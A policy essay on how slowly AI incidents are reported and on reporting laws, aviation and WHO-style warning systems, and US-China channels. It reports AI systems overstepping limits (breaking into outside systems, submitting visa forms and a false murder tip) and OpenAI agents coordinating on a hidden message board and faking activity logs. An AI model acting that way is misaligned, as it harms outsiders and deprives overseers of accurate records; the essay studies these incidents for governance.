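When a model has an accident during a test, its developer may not know for months that there is anything to report, whereas the companies behind the encryption warning knew what they had found and could choose whom to tell. In 2026 Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems, applied for American visas and sent police a false tip about a murder, and the company often found out long afterwards. California's reporting law almost certainly didn't cover the tip or the visa applications, and the New York law that takes effect in January wouldn't have covered them either. Laws that covered more kinds of incident would help, but probably less than better monitoring.

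### How slowly the news travelled at Anthropic

On July 18 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips from the public about killings in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the site's tip form as if it might know something about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

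The State Department learned a day later that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department had not processed any of them.

Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms and accessing data behind a fee. The company named none of the organisations involved, because names could expose weaknesses in their systems and the organisations had asked not to be named. The security concern is a good reason for secrecy when a server has a flaw, but a poor one when the case involves a form that anybody can fill in. Even so, the police and a State Department official spoke about their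 own cases the same day.

| Accident | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to an outside system | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| False murder tip | July 18 | Probably late September | October 7 | October 9 |

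The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The actual delay was 81 days. But the White House said Anthropic had discovered its incidents in late September. If the tip was one of them, the company took about ten weeks to notice it and only one or two more to tell the police. In that case, a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by between four days and two weeks.

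The January accident took even longer to find. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude got into real systems during hacking tests, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. The scan had missed some tests with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the missed tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and among them was a fourth case, the January accident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

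That search found no other cases as serious as the four. The visa applications and the tip were apparently discovered a few weeks later, perhaps because a search for break-ins can easily miss a web form. Anthropic considers them much less severe, which seems right, since nobody acted on them. But they show how long a model can deal with outsiders in its developer's name without the developer knowing.

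All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, so it had a real connection. Any other developer using that partner would have wanted to know this quickly. A member of the Frontier Model Forum could pass on a warning voluntarily, but only after noticing the problem.

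### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a case where the company reacted more forcefully. A research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, so it must have known of the problem by September 20. It is less clear how long the model had been connected by then and which outsiders OpenAI told during the pause.

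OpenAI had done worse in the summer, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The intrusion went on for several days and reached accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face detected it, according to a California Assembly committee paper. OpenAI had seen irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. By November, OpenAI's frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

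The November account came out at least a month after the pause ended, which was early enough for other developers to improve their own containment. But any developer whose model was using a similar opening in September needed to know then. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be discreet, because competitors who learn of a halt to frontier training can infer that its next model may be late.

### What companies must report

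The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. California's law has been in force since the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

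| | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

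*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, presents the 72-hour limit as a major difference from California. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But a short deadline only helps if the law covers the accident. California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical words, as Arnold and Llerena point out. There are four kinds:

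- someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

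The false tip fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police rather than Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 may not count as a frontier model either, since SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and encourages, but does not require, reports about smaller ones. The visa applications don't fit because they also injured nobody and the model did not deceive its developer. Neither accident looks like a serious incident under EU law, which requires harm such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

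The case of OpenAI's research model is less clear. If the model hid what it was doing from OpenAI's staff, the fourth category might apply, although limited internet access doesn't by itself show a higher risk of catastrophe. A company might well stop training as a precaution and still conclude that it had nothing to report. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so they probably don't cover an unreleased research model. The Code fits this year's accidents better than the American laws do, because it sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

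At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious view in July. They thought that the agents arguably deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to make them escape, but that it would be hard to prove a materially higher risk of catastrophe with little financial loss and no injuries.

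They also object that, under the definition, a company has to know whether its model was being deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether it must report. But a report is supposed to start the investigation that would find this out. A spokesperson for the emergency office replied that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reply for a stolen laptop or a phishing email, but it is less convincing for an unreleased model that breaks into another company, which is close to what most people would expect such a law to cover.

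OpenAI seems to agree. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits.

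### What stays confidential

California's short incident reports are closed to public records requests, so few people will read them. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries, usually every three months, of how risky they think their internal use of frontier models is.

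Because of this secrecy, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report in September. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The yearly totals will help a little, but a total of zero could mean that the year was safe, that the definition of a reportable incident was narrow, or that companies didn't look for incidents.

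The reporting rules also don't require a developer to warn the company whose servers its model is attacking, although that company is the organisation most able to limit the damage in an emergency. The developer must tell only the state, and the police or another authority if a life is in danger. Trade secrets and hazardous information are weak reasons for not warning the company, because a message such as "one of our models is in your network, and these are its accounts" reveals little that a competitor or an attacker could use.

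*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide early how to sort it. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the state's emergency office and another Anthropic, so some of its advice may reach the people who have to carry it out. The office already runs an online portal where developers and the public can file reports. Hugging Face could have filed one in July, even though OpenAI was not required to.

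### What METR saw that the public didn't

An outside reviewer can read material that a company won't publish and tell everyone else whether it matters. Anthropic, which publishes a risk report every three to six months, judged as of July 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR published a review of that claim on October 20, after reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report.

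METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

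So the redactions had made the company look better than it was, at least on monitoring. Readers of the review can learn this without seeing the examples, but they have to trust METR on how much weaker the monitoring is. They also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection and had a better reason for withholding the examples than avoiding embarrassment. METR's criticism is easier to believe than praise would have been, because a reviewer that depends on a company for access has little to gain by annoying it. The accidents that Anthropic took weeks or months to notice also suggest that its monitoring is weak.

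METR may not agree with Anthropic for long, though. Their judgement rests on the limits of the models, so it needs repeating whenever the models improve, and Anthropic has released newer ones since July.

METR's earlier review of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can narrow an outside investigation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine what its agents did between June 26 and July 13, which left out the irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. These limits excluded what OpenAI knew in May and what it did about it. The reviewers found that around 1,200 agents had come across a hidden message board where agents left notes for each other, that 700 of them joined the attack, and that some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Nathan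 Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised their report but noted that it barely touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

A company can also decide not to let outsiders examine an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic risk report with one incident redacted. Claude had read the redacted passage, judged the incident important and said that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Claude's assessment of its own maker's redactions is no substitute for an independent review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not asked for one.

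### The White House accord and its auditors

More companies will soon have outside auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines followed on December 3, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim for an independent committee of its board to have met to review compliance.

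The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the pledge's deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The contract's terms will matter more than its date, since an auditor allowed to see only 18 days of logs will miss whatever happened on other days. It would help if each company published what its auditor may see, whom the auditor may tell, and who can end the contract, which it could do without revealing hazardous information or trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft, both large developers, are not among the six companies that made the pledges.

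The administration is stricter about accidents than about audits. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the task force declared that all AI companies must immediately report incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". It also wanted companies to tell the affected organisations and the public, which is more than any of the state laws requires. But Curi and colleagues noted that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. It also didn't define an incident. Read literally, it applies every time a test model fills in a visa form, so companies will probably decide for themselves what to report.

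### No-blame reporting or public disclosure

Aviation offers a model for getting people to report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

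The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others report errors and near misses. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA staff remove identifying details, alert whoever can fix the problem, and put the reports in a public database. In return, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for people who report within ten days and meet certain other conditions. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

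The argument for something similar in AI is that companies are now better off not looking for accidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, told the people affected and published its findings, and the task force responded by accusing it of "fraudulent use" of government systems. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided criticism. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that voluntary disclosure brings the most scrutiny to the most cooperative companies, and they suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. Most such accidents also do little damage, so society loses little by not punishing them.

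Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots, because tens of thousands of flights cross the United States every day, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who followed the news would have recognized OpenAI in a report that a model had escaped during a hacking test and broken into an AI platform. A company's engineers are the people most like pilots, since they may notice an accident before the managers do and could lose their jobs for reporting it. SB 53 already lets some employees report to the state confidentially, though it is meant for serious dangers rather than ordinary mistakes.

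Public disclosure has the advantage of reaching people nobody thought to tell. On July 21, OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own. The timing doesn't prove that the first disclosure prompted the second, but Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for them. Publicity also led California's attorney general to open an investigation, legislators to hold a hearing, and OpenAI to change its mind about the law. Confidential reports to the state might not have had these effects.

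Aviation uses both approaches. Near misses go to NASA without blame, but airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them and publishes its findings. A similar division would work for AI. A developer that finds a near miss in its own logs and reports it promptly would face no penalty for the mistake. If its model reached somebody else's system, the developer would have to tell the owner immediately and the public once the flaw was fixed. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack was an accident. The false tip was probably a near miss for the public, but Anthropic should still have told the police the day it found it.

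The waiver should depend on how thoroughly a company looks for accidents, as well as how fast it reports them. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, as it does in California, a developer can avoid it by keeping poor logs. A regulator could require developers to review any test that had a live internet connection within a few days of running it, and deny the waiver to those that don't. In July, that rule might have revealed the Philadelphia tip within a week.

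Companies would also need to trust whoever receives the reports. California divides the work much as aviation does: its emergency office collects reports and its attorney general brings cases. But the attorney general may handle the reports too, and the reporting rules offer no protection to a company that reports its own mistake. Pilots in the 1970s had similar worries about reporting their mistakes to the FAA, before NASA began collecting the reports instead.

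## Warnings between governments

A company's report can reach an official in Sacramento or Brussels and go no further, because no worldwide rule requires a government to warn others about an AI emergency. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, include such a rule for disease, and several researchers want something similar for AI. Through those regulations, other governments heard about COVID-19 within days, but the regulations could not force China to share the details it was withholding. In many AI emergencies, another country could start protecting itself without the model weights or methods, as long as it was told which accounts, servers or people to look for. It would also have to believe the warning, which is harder if the sender is a rival.

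### How the health regulations work

Each country runs an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When local doctors report something urgent, the national government has 48 hours to assess it. Any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human flu goes straight to WHO. For anything else, including an illness of unknown cause, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
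- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, and then keep sending case numbers and laboratory results. Officials can answer yes to two before anyone knows the cause or how many people will die.

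WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the government concerned to confirm the information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government won't cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

For the most serious events, WHO's Director-General calls an emergency committee of outside experts, including at least one proposed by the affected country. The committee advises the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an international emergency. A declaration comes with recommendations, which countries do not have to follow.

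### The first weeks of COVID-19

On December 31, 2019, Wuhan's health commission posted a notice on its website about pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO staff found it before China had notified them. WHO asked for confirmation on January 1, and China replied on January 3, about a day late, reporting 44 patients. WHO told its members and the public on January 5.

This was little more than a warning, with no genome or named virus, but news of the cluster was enough for some governments to act. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on December 31. Thailand started screening arrivals on January 3 and found the first confirmed case outside China.

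The regulations did much less to get the details from China. WHO could ask for the genome and for evidence of spread between people, but it could not penalize Chinese officials for withholding them. The emergency committee met on January 22 and 23 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. The Director-General declared one on January 30, when 18 other countries already had cases. An independent panel that WHO set up at its members' request concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the first meeting, and that too many governments then spent February waiting to see what would happen. In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) similarly blame WHO's lack of enforcement powers, along with disputes over the virus's origin and widespread distrust of experts.

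An AI version would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. The rule on unofficial reports may be the most useful one to copy. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. Under such a rule, an international body could have asked the US government about the attack on the day it was disclosed. Requiring governments to report within 24 hours would not help much by itself, because the 24 hours start only when the government learns of an incident. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, so the speed of international warnings would depend on domestic law.

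### What countries want in return

Governments sometimes want something in return for what they share. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia doubted it could afford.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to settle such terms in advance. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, with at least half of that share free. WHO members adopted the agreement on May 20, 2025, but left the details of this exchange to an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

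In May 2026 WHO's members gave the negotiators another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the African countries and the European Union presented competing plans. Both would use WHO-coordinated laboratories, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts, but they differ on who would hold the samples and data, who could pass them on, and when a user would owe something in return. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should include standard contracts or only minimum terms, in which case WHO would have to bargain with each manufacturer. Writing for an advocacy group for developing countries, Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) reported that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover. After another round in November, WHO gave May 2027 as the target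 for finishing the annex (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

In a virus outbreak, poorer countries often have samples they can use to bargain for vaccines made in richer ones. Most countries have less to bargain with in an AI emergency, because the United States and China have most of the dangerous models and most of the tools for repairing the damage. Other countries would still have some evidence, such as the logs from an attack on a hospital in Jakarta. Indonesia could reasonably ask for access to a restricted model before handing those logs over, much as Germany's central bank demanded access to Mythos.

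The duty to notify WHO has stayed in force throughout the argument over the annex because it doesn't depend on anyone receiving vaccines. An AI agreement should also keep warnings separate from bargaining over logs and access to models, so that governments share warnings unconditionally from the start, even if the bargaining takes years.

### Which AI incidents to report

A duty to notify other governments must be limited to some AI incidents, because too many are recorded each year for any foreign ministry to deal with a warning about each one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reproduces figures in which recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from monitoring the news, so they partly reflect how much journalists write about AI.

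Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which officials would apply in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, they discard it.
2. Does existing law exclude it, as with some military uses? If so, they discard it.
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of control? If so, they escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, they assess the whole group together.
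5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help? Severe harm that also spreads across borders leads to escalation.
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share? If so, they send an alert.

Escalation means countries need to coordinate a response, while an alert calls only for sharing information or offering support. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases.

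| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Anthropic's coding tool | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe as a group |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe as a group |
| Russian influence campaigns using AI | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |
| Russian websites planting propaganda in training data | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |
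| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Limited harm; operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI not a cause of the shooting |

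The criteria worked well for the espionage case, which was sudden and severe. But at least three of the five escalated cases are slow campaigns or continuing harms rather than emergencies. Two of the results also depended on a generous reading of the severity scale. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, so another assessor might not have escalated them. The health regulations avoid this problem by counting answers, so an event can qualify without an extreme score on any one question.

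The first criterion is the most worrying in an emergency. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence about AI's role, but they still discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The health regulations covered the pneumonia in Wuhan even before Chinese doctors knew its cause. A suspected role for AI should likewise be enough for an alert.

If the criteria had applied to later events, the Hugging Face attack would probably have been escalated at once as a loss of control. The December warning about encryption fits the criteria poorly, because nobody had yet been harmed and the immediate triggers don't include discoveries, such as a weakness in widely used encryption. An AI agreement would need a separate trigger for such discoveries.

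Officials also need someone to tell them that a criterion has been met. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the work, Gomez and Machado (2026) point out that intelligence agencies and journalists found some influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a December 2025 meeting where 36 experts from 12 countries disagreed about whether the word "incident" should include near misses and deliberate misuse. They also thought that most incidents still come to light through the press, social media and lawsuits.

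### What to exchange before an emergency

A warning is more useful if each side already knows what the other will do with it. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much would prevent it, cooperation collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

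Sharing emergency plans would work best within one country, where an authority can reward good plans. The United States and China have no authority above them, and a detailed plan would show a rival how to provoke a shutdown or stay just below the threshold for one. They could still exchange short versions covering basics such as which office to call and what it can order a company to do.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, looks at the information itself. The American and British AI institutes see more than their foreign partners because the leading companies are in their countries. Thurnherr asks whether each type of information is proprietary, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, and arrives at roughly these groups:

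| Advice | Types of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed testing methods, forecasts, test results for models already released |
| Withhold from the group for now | Test results and access before release, weights and other company secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

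The institutes have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold information. Companies voluntarily provide much of what the institutes know, and may stop if it reaches competitors. Testing methods can include ways of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, so a leak could help someone misuse the model.

Much of what an emergency would require is in the last group. An institute that followed this advice could spend years helping its partners prepare and still be unable to send them an unreleased model's results in an emergency. Thurnherr would still let the institute send its partners a less detailed report or share the sensitive version with one trusted ally. The US government did the latter when it briefed Britain about the encryption weaknesses.

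### The channels that exist

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members promised to share research, test results and methods "as appropriate", which commits them to very little. China is not a member. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes a rapid response network among the institutes that would include China and bind members to exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. Countries could also sign bilateral notification agreements, which would take months rather than the years a treaty needs.

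China's domestic system for AI emergencies is more developed than outsiders might expect. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national emergency plan of February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow China's usual four phases of preparing, monitoring, responding and recovering. They recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

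These are guidelines for service providers. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks too. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but didn't publish the results, so a foreign government would have little to compare a later warning against. Still, a country that grades incidents by severity could use those grades to set a rule for when to contact other countries.

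In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York beforehand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next due by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

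ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The US promises a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and China promises one for "AI incidents". The sentence about the channel in each announcement neither defines an incident nor sets a deadline for reporting one. On November 10, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

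### When a bare warning is enough

Whether another country could act without the weights or methods depends on the emergency.

| What the warning is about | What it would need to include | What the other country could then do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that already has a public fix | Which fix to install | Tell owners to install it |
| A model attacking outside systems | Its accounts, its servers and when it began | Block them and look for intrusions |
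| Someone building a biological weapon with a model's help | Who and where they are, and the type of weapon | Send the police and alert hospitals |
| Stolen weights | Which model, its size and its most dangerous abilities | Ask cloud companies to watch for it and strengthen likely targets |
| A model that finds flaws nobody has fixed | The flaws themselves, or use of the model | Very little until it has them |

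In the first four cases, neither commercial secrecy nor hazardous information is a good reason to stay silent. In the last case, which Project Glasswing dealt with, a warning alone would mostly cause alarm.

A warning also has to reach someone who can use it. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many British hospitals had not installed the fix, and some shut down their systems because central advice came too late. The information was public, but the hospitals needed someone to turn it into instructions.

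A warning between governments sometimes adds nothing because the harm is already public. In December 2025, Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, and every government could read about it in the news. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, French police raided the offices of the social network X, and Britain opened an investigation. Grok's developer, xAI, then blocked the images only where they were illegal. Just Security rightly treats this as a failure of coordination. A duty to notify would not have prevented it, but a shared duty to respond, which Just Security also proposes, might have.

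### Whether a rival would believe it

A government that receives a warning from a rival has to consider that the warning may be a trick. An American warning about a Chinese open-weight model would also help American companies that sell closed ones. A request to pause training could be an attempt to catch up. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States and China can't agree even on basic facts about AI, and that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its models' weights and training.

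But a government doesn't need to be sure before it acts. Suppose that it thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain kind of emergency is under way. It expects its rival to send a warning in 90% of real emergencies, and to send a false one with probability b when there is no emergency. After a warning arrives, the chance that the emergency is real is:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × b)

| Chance of a false warning (b) | Chance that the emergency is real |
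|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 9% |

A precaution is worth taking if this chance is greater than its cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Checking hospital networks for a list of suspicious accounts might cost 5% of the harm it would prevent, so it makes sense even if the rival is a habitual liar. Shutting down data centres might cost half as much as the harm, and would make sense only in the first row. These numbers are invented, but distrust seems mainly to block expensive responses. A warning is also easier to believe when the sender asks only for cheap precautions, since the sender would gain little by making it up.

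If responding to a warning would be expensive, the sender would need to offer evidence. It could take expensive steps itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption. A third country could check the finding, as Britain did in December, though Beijing would probably prefer a country less close to Washington, such as Singapore. Tests inside a secure enclave might one day let a rival's experts confirm what a model can do without seeing its weights, but the experts would first have to trust the chip and whoever runs it.

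The sender has reasons to hesitate too. A government that warns a rival about stolen model weights admits to weak security, possibly to the thief. The US government cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models in June, so it is unlikely to send Beijing much detail about the next model. At first, each side would probably send no more than short warnings with identifying details and a request for easy precautions. The two governments could begin with minor incidents that both can check afterwards, because each accurate warning would lower the false-alarm rate that the other side expects.
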